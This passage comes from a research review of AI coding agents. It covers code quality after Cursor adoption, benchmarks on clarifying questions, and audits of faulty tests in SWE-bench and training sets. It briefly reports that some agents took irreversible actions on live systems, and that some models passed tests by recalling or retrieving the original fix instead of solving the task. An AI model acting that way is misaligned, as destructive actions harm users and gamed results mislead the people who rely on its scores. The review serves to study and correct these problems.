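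Reviewers can be polite and still demanding, so the tone of their comments is poor evidence that they let redundant code through. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The advice from Huang and colleagues doesn't depend on their explanation. They recommend that reviewers actively look for duplicated logic and that developers of agents measure reuse as well as passed tests.

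### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the people who would normally clean up an agent's code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the settings files that Cursor users often save in a repository. They compared them with 1,380 projects that had the same main language and a similar history of activity but no such files, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of the company that doubled its pull requests.

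In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits, but these gains had disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings and code complexity remained higher than expected, by an average of 30% and 42% over the whole period. Duplication was 7% higher, but that increase could easily be chance.

Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole project, and a larger program usually has more of each. In a further analysis that accounted for the growth of the code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the 42% increase in complexity therefore seems to come from having more code, and a smaller part from code that is more complicated for its size. The 42% still matters to maintainers, who have to look after all of the code, but the 9% is a better measure of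 how Cursor changed the way the code was written.

The researchers also found that projects slowed down after their complexity or warnings rose. But they estimate that it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, and the actual increases were far smaller. They think that many developers instead tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. In support of this explanation, projects did speed up in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. Warnings and complexity also rose more in those months.

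Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many of them probably had little formal review. A company with required reviews might catch more of the problems. The versions of Cursor studied are also old, and many projects in both groups may have used other AI tools, which would make the measured effects smaller. The researchers recommend that teams expand their quality checks as their output grows, for instance by scheduling time to simplify code when warnings or complexity pass a limit.

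### An experiment that found no penalty

These studies measure features of code that ought to make it harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty directly. In late 2024, the researchers asked volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers, to add a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers and asked them to add another feature without AI. If AI assistance made code harder to maintain, the developers who inherited that code should have taken longer or produced worse code.

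The researchers found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of the code they wrote, whether the code they inherited was written with or without an AI assistant. They measured quality with test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) and CodeHealth, a score from the lead author's employer, CodeScene, that penalises known signs of hard-to-maintain code. When the first developer habitually used AI, the inherited code may have led to slightly better scores, though this estimate was uncertain. In the first part of the experiment, the median time was 30.7% shorter with an assistant.

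The study was too small to rule out a modest penalty. Its second part was meant to have 128 people but had 75, which gave it a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

The developers in the first part were not assigned to AI at random either. Those who liked working with assistants used them, and this group had more Java beginners. Their code was no harder to build on even though they were less experienced, which makes the result somewhat more favourable to AI. The researchers tried to adjust for Java skill and AI experience in part of their analysis, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

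### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different kinds of work.

| Study | Who wrote the code | Later work on it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Agents alone | Two to seven further stages by the same agent | Erosion and verbosity rose in about three quarters of runs |
| Huang and colleagues | Agents or people | Not studied | Agents' new functions more often resembled existing ones, in one project |
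| He, Miller and colleagues | Developers, many using Cursor | Months of ordinary development | Warnings and complexity rose, mostly because there was more code |
| Borg and colleagues | Developers with or without an assistant | One feature by a different person | No clear difference in time or quality |

The amount of human control probably explains much of the difference. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, developers used assistants that answered questions and suggested code, and they decided what to keep. In SlopCodeBench, no person was there to reject an agent's bad design. Borg and colleagues point out that their experiment took place before autonomous coding agents became common, so it can't show that code from such agents is easy to maintain.

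Adding one feature also gives a program little time to decay. In SlopCodeBench, a function became a problem because the agent added a few more branches to it at each stage, and any one of those additions might have looked reasonable to a reviewer. In their experiment, Borg and colleagues could also have missed an effect as small as the 9% rise in complexity in the Cursor study.

The results on duplication may conflict because the researchers counted it differently. The Cursor study used a tool that typically counts a duplicate only when at least ten statements in a row are identical, or a similar amount of text matches. It would miss a function that an agent had rewritten with different code, which is what Huang and colleagues were looking for.

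An experiment that combined the two approaches would be more informative than any of these studies alone. Researchers could take programs that agents had extended through eight stages and programs that people had written from the same requests, then assign them at random to developers new to the code. The time those developers needed for the next change would show how much the decay slows later work. Some of the developers should use agents, since an agent may handle a 240-line function better than a person would, or may only add more code to it.

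## Tasks with information missing: guessing or asking

When a request is ambiguous, an agent can also write correct, tidy code that nobody wanted. Suppose the web service with the registration page now has a few thousand users, and someone on the team tells the agent to let them delete their accounts. The agent could reasonably write code that removes a user's data from the database at once, or code that marks the account as closed, hides it, and keeps the data for 30 days in case the user changes their mind.

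A weak test might register a user called ada, delete her account and check that she can no longer log in. Both programs pass this test, but with the first, ada can never get her data back. With the second she can, but nobody else can take her username for a month, and a search of the database will still find her email address. A stricter test could look for her data after the deletion, but its author would have to know whether the data should still be there.

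### Four ways to end up with the wrong program

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, a benchmark of unclear requests, start from clear programming problems and spoil each one in three ways.

Researchers may remove the **goal** from a task, so that the request describes some data but not what to do with it. In one of their examples, a request to add up the even numbers in a list becomes a request to "process" the list. For the web service, the equivalent might be a message saying that 400 accounts have been unused for a year and asking for a script to handle them.

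They may instead remove a **constraint**, which they call a premise. For example, a request to let users delete their accounts might leave out that the team has to keep invoices for the tax authorities after a customer's account is gone. The request sounds complete without this, so the agent has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Or they may replace an exact word with an **ambiguous term**, such as "organize" for "sort". "Delete" is ambiguous in the same way, since programmers use it both for erasing data and for hiding it. (The categories overlap. The missing 30-day rule could count as a missing constraint or as an unclear use of "delete".)

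Sometimes an agent misreads a clear instruction. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for an update to a README file, the text that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

A good question can fix the first three problems, but an agent that has misread a clear instruction sees no reason to ask one. A better safeguard is for the agent to state briefly what it will change before it starts, so the user can object.

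Agents tend to overlook gaps in the details of a task. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents established before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a change, and did worse on how parts of the program connect, how the project arranges its code and what its data means. Codex covered only about 42% of the points on code structure and data, and Claude Code covered 54% of those on structure. An agent can often find this information in the repository, so it should look there before asking. For example, the agents that ported Bun could look up most answers in the old program.

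### When a question pays for itself

A simple rule for the remaining gaps is to ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of the question

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team wants the other kind of deletion, and changing the program later would take 60 minutes. Guessing then leads to an average of 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework. If somebody can answer a question in five minutes, the agent should ask. If the chance of a wrong guess is only 5%, the average rework is 3 minutes, so the agent should guess and record the assumption in the pull request. Guessing and asking take the same time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%.

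The rule assumes that the answer removes the error, but the user may not know the answer or the agent may misunderstand it. If only one question in three leads to the right program, a question about the 30% guess saves 6 minutes on average instead of 18, barely more than the 5 minutes it takes. Asking also takes longer if the agent has to wait until morning for a reply, although it may be able to work on something else in the meantime.

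Rework doesn't measure the harm of a mistake that can't be undone. If an agent deletes closed accounts immediately when it shouldn't, some users will lose data that nobody can restore, so even a 5% chance of error is a good reason to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a paper on vague instructions for running servers and databases, cites cases in which agents from several companies took irreversible actions on live systems. An agent that can't reach anyone should choose the option that is easier to reverse, which here means keeping the closed accounts, since the team can still erase them later.

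An early wrong guess wastes more time in a long task because later work builds on it. If an agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong kind of deletion at the start of a five-hour job, and a wrong choice means redoing everything, guessing loses 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes on average, which makes the question worth asking. Long tasks also involve more choices. If an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The agent can put all ten questions in one message to interrupt the user only once.

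People also supervise complex work less closely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found some form of human oversight in 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of their actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The figures cover programs that use Anthropic's models through its public interface. With less oversight, a wrong guess is likely to go uncorrected for longer.

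*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tests how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses its value during a task. Information about the goal helped only if it arrived in roughly the first 10% of the task, while information about the inputs helped until about halfway. In 300 sessions where agents could choose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked any questions.

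### Ambig-SWE: issues stripped of their details

The rule works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR also used. Each problem comes with an issue, a user's bug report or request for a change, that human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. The researchers told the model GPT-4o to reduce each issue to a short summary too vague for an agent to solve the problem.

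They compared three settings:

| Setting | What the agent received | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue and the developers' discussion of it | Not possible |
| Hidden | The summary | Not possible |
| Interaction | The summary, with a note that the user had more details | Required |

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the original issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changes. If the answer wasn't in this material, it had to reply, "I don't have that information."

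All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than in the Hidden setting, but significantly fewer than in the Full setting. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full result, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%.

The paper's best-known result is that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%", the largest gain among the models. This gain is relative to the Hidden setting, so a model that solved 20% of the problems from the summaries would solve about 35% after asking questions. It does not mean that agents solved 74% of the problems or recovered 74% of what they had lost.

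The design also makes questions look more useful than they might be in ordinary work. The researchers made the summaries vague on purpose, but they found that naturally vague issues contain more code, error messages and other technical details. The simulated user also knew which files to change, which many people who report bugs would not. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems when it got file locations from the user and 38% when it didn't. But it got file locations for only 9% of the problems, and those may have been easier to begin with.

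In a separate experiment, the agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers used three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, which was to ask when given the summary and to go ahead when given the full issue. A model that never asked would score 50%.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
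|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even at its best, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 18% of the summaries. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama did so for nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen never asked under any prompt. Telling an agent to ask more questions may therefore only make it ask more often, without helping it recognise when it should. The test was also fairly easy, since a vague summary looks very different from a detailed bug report. A single missing constraint, such as the rule about invoices, would be much harder to notice.

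### Results for models from 2026

The models in Ambig-SWE are now old. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and a starter project. There is no limit on how long it can question a simulated client, and a second model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. The agent then has to build the software without further help, and it completes the task only if the software passes every test.

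GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%). The difference is well within the margin of error, and GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because it helped create the tasks and tests.

Newer models still need the missing information. The researchers also measured how much the questions helped two of the other models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with them, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%.

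The 6% and 5% figures probably make the agents' guesses look worse than they were. The tests depend on details such as how to start the program and how it presents its output. An agent that couldn't ask may have failed a whole task over a detail that a real client would have left to the programmer. The instructions also told the agents to ask about important details, so the results don't show whether these models would have asked without being told to.

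SWE-Clar also measures how often errors remain after the client answers the agent's questions. After the conversation with the client, a separate run of the same agent was asked what the client wanted. Depending on the model, its answers were wrong for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the original request had left out but the client had later explained in full. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but the software failed the tests for it. Asking a user to confirm the agent's understanding could catch the misunderstandings, but not the cases where the agent understood the requirement and the software still failed.

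### CLARITI: fewer and better questions

A user who gets too many questions may stop answering them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask only questions that are likely to help and that the user can probably answer.

The researchers took 112 SWE-bench issues that human annotators had judged seriously incomplete and sorted the missing information into six categories: details of the error, the expected behaviour, how to implement the change, outside references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. They then made incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues by removing one or more of these categories from each, and had an agent attempt 700 of them. It solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

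To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers used Shapley values, which divide a combined effect among its causes. Suppose an agent solves 20% of problems with no extra information, 36% with the error message, 24% with the software version and 44% with both. The error message adds 16 points when it is added first and 20 when it is added after the version, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. The version adds 4 points when it is added first and 8 when it is added second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the full 24-point gain.

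Error details had the highest value in the study (0.183), compared with 0.098 for implementation details and 0.057 for the expected behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative. The researchers also argue that the information users omit most often is not the most valuable, but the paper's figures on omissions conflict. The text gives 65% as the share of issues missing the expected behaviour and 33% as the share missing error details, while the table has these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error details were both the most valuable information and the most often missing, which undermines the argument.

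The researchers then looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the answer was in the original issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or run, such as an error message, a version number or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings. This standard leaves out some questions that real users could answer, because they can run a command and report a result that wasn't in the original issue.

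#### How the reward worked

The obvious way to train CLARITI would have been to reward questions that led an agent to solve the problem. That would have meant running a full coding agent for every set of questions, which was too expensive. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the questions themselves. Another model scored each set from 0 to 1 on four properties:

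- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue.
- **Diversity:** the share that are neither generic nor repetitive.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full issue can answer.
- **Relevance:** a score that gives more weight to the categories with higher Shapley values.

The reward is the average of the four scores. For example, suppose CLARITI asks four questions. One repeats something in the issue, none are generic, two are answerable, and the relevance score is 0.6. The reward is (0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 4, or about 0.71.

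Scoring follows that order, and a set that does too badly at any stage gets no reward at all. This matters because the properties can conflict. For instance, a question about something already in the issue is easy to answer, so a model rewarded only for answerability would learn to ask useless questions.

#### What the questions achieved

On 250 incomplete issues, an agent solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three issues. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. CLARITI's main advantage is therefore that the agent solved about as many issues with 41% fewer questions.

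CLARITI's reported success rate was 88% of the 41.6% achieved with full issues. The agent reached 54% of the full-issue rate without asking any questions, so the 88% figure overstates how much the questions helped. The table therefore shows how much of the gap between incomplete and full information the questions closed.

| Agent | No questions | With questions | Full information | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
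| Seed OSS 36B, with CLARITI asking | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in SWE-Clar | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, in SWE-Clar | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

In SWE-Clar, agents had to build much of a program to a client's requirements, while CLARITI's agent only had to fix an existing program. The last column therefore doesn't show that CLARITI asks better questions than the newer models.

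When CLARITI was trained without the answerability score in its reward, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. When it was trained without the relevance score, the rate was 32.0%. This suggests that asking questions the user can answer matters more than targeting exactly the right category.

Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by the researchers' standard, about the same as GPT-5's. CLARITI asks all its questions before the agent starts work, so it can't ask about a problem the agent finds halfway through. It also has more trouble than GPT-5 with gaps that only someone who understands the code well would notice.

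### Evidence from real users

Unlike the simulated users in these experiments, real users may lack the relevant information or change their minds, and they may also be busy or annoyed.

Anthropic's study of real Claude Code sessions shows that agents now ask questions without special experimental prompts. On complex tasks, The Decoder reports, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that 35% of these stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context, so Claude Code still went ahead in some cases where a question might have helped. The figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and don't measure how often its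 questions led to better code.

Other researchers look for signs of trouble in users' replies. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions for cases where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, and counts a case only if the conversation contains direct evidence of it. This avoids speculation about what users meant, but excludes mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. If an agent deleted the invoices along with the accounts and the user didn't notice, the session might look like a success.

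Users' complaints also don't reliably show what caused a mistake. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a reply as a correction when the user says the agent made an error, misunderstood, or did something other than what they asked. A clearer request might have prevented only some of these problems, so the number of corrections can't show how many mistakes better instructions would prevent.

*SWE-Together* (2026) uses simulated users based on recorded sessions with real people, and checks that they keep to the original user's aims. It also counts how often the simulated users have to correct each agent, which reveals differences between agents that may not be visible in the finished code. These users are more realistic than ones with a complete list of requirements, but the simulation can only draw on what the real person said in the recorded session.

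In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, real clients mentioned on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but the rest came up later, and some clients may not have known what they wanted until they saw a working version. For those requirements, an early demonstration would probably be more useful than another question. A trial that randomly decided which real users an agent could question would be the best way to find out whether the time saved is worth the interruptions.

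### Longer and more formal specifications

A team can avoid some questions by writing more down before the agent starts. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna did much better when given complete requirements than when it asked its own questions, which is good evidence for this. But the results don't account for the effort of writing those requirements, and the model still failed a quarter of the tasks with them. Longer requirements can also contradict themselves or the tests.

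Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe steps from an informal request to a structured document, then to rules a computer can check, and finally to a formal specification. They suggest each step reduces misunderstandings but takes more effort, so beyond some point the extra precision may not be worth it. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on where that point is.

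A formal specification states, in a mathematical language, what a program must do. For the web service, it might state that once an account is deleted, no table in the database contains any record linked to that user. Software can sometimes prove that the code meets the specification for every possible user, which ordinary tests cannot do. The second program would fail immediately because it keeps the data for 30 days.

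But this specification is wrong if the team has to keep invoices, and a proof would only confirm that the program deletes them. Formal methods can prove that the code matches the specification, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches what the team wants. Formal methods therefore do little to help when nobody thought to mention a constraint.

Gabriella Gonzalez's blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) makes a broader objection, disputing that specifications are simpler than the code they describe. *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026) explains the economic side of her argument. If writing a specification precise enough for an agent takes about as much thought as programming, the team has not avoided the hard part and has another long document to review.

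*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs. Adding detail makes the set smaller, but the author can stop once every reasonable program in it would be satisfactory. For account deletion, the team might need only three sentences: "The service keeps a closed account for 30 days, then erases everything except the invoices. During that time the user can restore the account. Nobody else can take the username until the account is erased." These sentences settle the choices that matter to the team and leave the rest, such as function names and code layout, to the agent.

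The reply is convincing when many programs would be acceptable, which is probably true of most ordinary features. Gonzalez's objection is stronger when nearly every detail matters, as in calculating a tax bill, because a complete description of the rules may be as long and intricate as the program. Even the three sentences took some programming knowledge to write, since the writer had to realise that deletion affects usernames and invoices. This is also accepted in the reply, which includes the argument that programmers are still needed to write specifications.

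## When the task text and the tests disagree: audits of two coding benchmarks

In most benchmarks and training exercises, an agent can't ask a user about details the task leaves out, so it has to guess, and hidden tests check its guesses. It can do everything the text asks and still fail because a test requires something the text never mentions. Since 2024, auditors have looked for such tests in benchmarks and, more recently, in the tasks developers use for training.

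### How an old bug report becomes a task

The SWE-bench Verified problems in METR's study come from a larger collection, SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks according to *UTBoost* (2025). Each task starts from a GitHub issue and the pull request that resolved it. The pull request's fix becomes the reference solution, and its tests become the hidden tests.

Some hidden tests fail on the old code and must pass once the problem is solved. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. Before adding a task to a dataset, the dataset's makers check that the reference solution passes the tests and the old code doesn't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this shows only that a pass is possible. Other correct solutions may still fail the tests, and wrong ones may pass.

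Unstated requirements get into the tests because people write the issue first and the tests later. The issue often comes from a user who knows only that something is broken. The maintainers then discuss what to do, and the programmer chooses names and messages and writes tests for that particular fix. This works well for the project, but an agent given only the issue has no information about those decisions.

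OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its options and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires a warning that the option will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on while discussing the pull request.

### A correct fix that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another example. Pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes, but it ignored type hints, the notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds. A user reported this and wanted the diagram to show "a : String" when the code marks the variable `a` as text.

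Suppose an agent adds a few lines to the existing function that prepares the diagram, and the type now appears as requested. The project's own programmer had put the equivalent lines in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports at the start. The agent's version has no function with that name, so the import fails and Python stops before running any test in the file. The agent fails the task even though its diagram was never tested. It could have passed by putting the same lines in a function with the right name and location, without changing anything the user sees.

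A clarifying question wouldn't have helped much, because the user who reported the problem couldn't have known the name of a function nobody had written yet.

Other tests check for behaviour that the task doesn't describe. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with the same function. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

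### What the 2024 screening missed

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks with unclear text or unfair tests. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three rating each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on the new benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation, as in the pyreverse task. In 18.8%, the tests checked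 for behaviour that the text didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one reason for repeated failure, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The rate for the whole benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, and a model can pass a faulty test by guessing the right name or remembering it.

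OpenAI found signs of such memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task text didn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software. Tests with unstated requirements therefore favour models that have seen the answer. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge or a lucky guess, a model with neither could score at most about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

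The reviewers in 2024 probably missed these faults because it is hard to imagine every other correct solution while reading a test. They also weren't necessarily experts in the projects. A strong model's failed attempt makes a fault easier to see, because the attempt may be a correct solution that the tests reject. The screening concentrated on tests that were too strict, and reviewers could mention weak tests only in a general comment, so it is unsurprising that maintainers later refused many patches that had passed.

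These faults make it hard to say what share of real problems an agent can solve. They matter less when researchers compare two settings on the same tasks, as in the experiments with incomplete issues, because the same faulty tests apply to both.

### About 30% of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks. The reference solutions average 107 lines in four files, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. A professional engineer had reviewed every task, clarified its text and removed ambiguous tests. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, the data company that made the benchmark, said all the tasks had enough context to be solvable.

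In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had first compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers examined each task. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two results.

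| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

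- **Overly strict tests** require details of the implementation that the text doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out behaviour that the tests check and that an agent can't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Some broken tasks are still solvable, since a weak test makes a task easier to pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 27.4% were broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post reporting an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, as expected for a count that leaves out weak tests.

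OpenAI has an interest in blaming tasks for its models' failures, but Scale AI's own repair of the benchmark supports the finding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 391 tasks were repaired and 89 discarded, together 66% of the total. About half of these had only technical faults in the grading, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests and used up the computer's memory. In 141 other tasks the tests required something the text didn't state, in 15 the text contradicted the tests, and in 34 the tests were inadequate. These three groups make up 26% of the benchmark, close to the result from OpenAI's agents.

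The repairs also show that the task text caused some failures. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported the folder name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had passed this task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they tested passed. After comparing the text with the tests, Dan and colleagues also examined agents' failed attempts and found 39 more suspicious tasks.

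### What a model learns from a faulty test

Developers also use tasks built in the same way for reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for passing the tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) provides 32,079 such tasks, collected and filtered without manual checks. Faulty tests make benchmark scores wrong, and when they are used in training they also change how the model writes code.

In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each task several times. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0. The software then compares each attempt with the others in its group. In a simple version,

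advantage = attempt's reward − group's average reward

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Zhang and colleagues followed one task from the pandas library during training. The issue asked for a warning that one way of loading data would disappear, but the hidden test required the project's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test. The average reward was 0.25, so the two that passed had an advantage of 0.75 and the other six had −0.25. If a fairer test had accepted the four as well, the average would have been 0.75 and all six would have had an advantage of 0.25. The faulty test therefore discouraged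 four attempts that might have deserved encouragement, and rewarded the model for matching a sentence it could not have known from the task.

In another task, the issue was a request to split one function's long results into pages, but passing the tests required the same change to a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change and got no reward. The only attempt that passed also changed the second function. Training on this task rewards adding code nobody requested, the habit that reviewers complained about, although one task is not enough evidence to tell where agents get it.

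A weak test causes the opposite error by rewarding a wrong solution. In another pandas task, a patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's existing options.

An agent can also pass the tests by finding the original fix. Alibaba's Qwen Team examined this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Its agent passed 72.3% of the time when it retrieved material containing the solution, compared with 60.0% overall. Unless developers block or penalise such retrieval, training an agent to pass tests is likely to teach it to look for the answer instead of working it out.

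### Faults in the training tasks

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each requirement that the tests imposed on a solution. When either model flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, both wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution on that point, then ran the tests. The researchers counted a fault only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue.

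By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct solutions. The true share may be somewhat lower. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without AI help, they agreed on only 33 that the agent couldn't have worked out what the test required. They seldom found this problem among 30 requirements that the models had not flagged.

Wrong solutions also often passed the tests. By running code, the researchers confirmed that 26.1% of 1,854 different passing patches broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% were uncertain, so the real share may be higher.

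In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 17,861 tasks from three other collections. All the tasks had passed the usual check with the reference solution. In 30% of them, a plausible but wrong patch could earn the full reward. The researchers rejected another 4,028 tasks because the tests were too strict or checked the wrong thing. A single model made most of these judgements, though it had to run its wrong patches to test them.

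In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejects correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop never-solved tasks on the assumption that they are too hard. This removes many faulty tasks, but these do little harm because every attempt usually fails and the model learns nothing. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves remain, and they made up about a fifth of the groups from which it learned.

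### Does cleaning the tasks improve the model?

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets were about equally difficult for it. The table shows the share of new tasks the model solved, averaged over three training runs for each set.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
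| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

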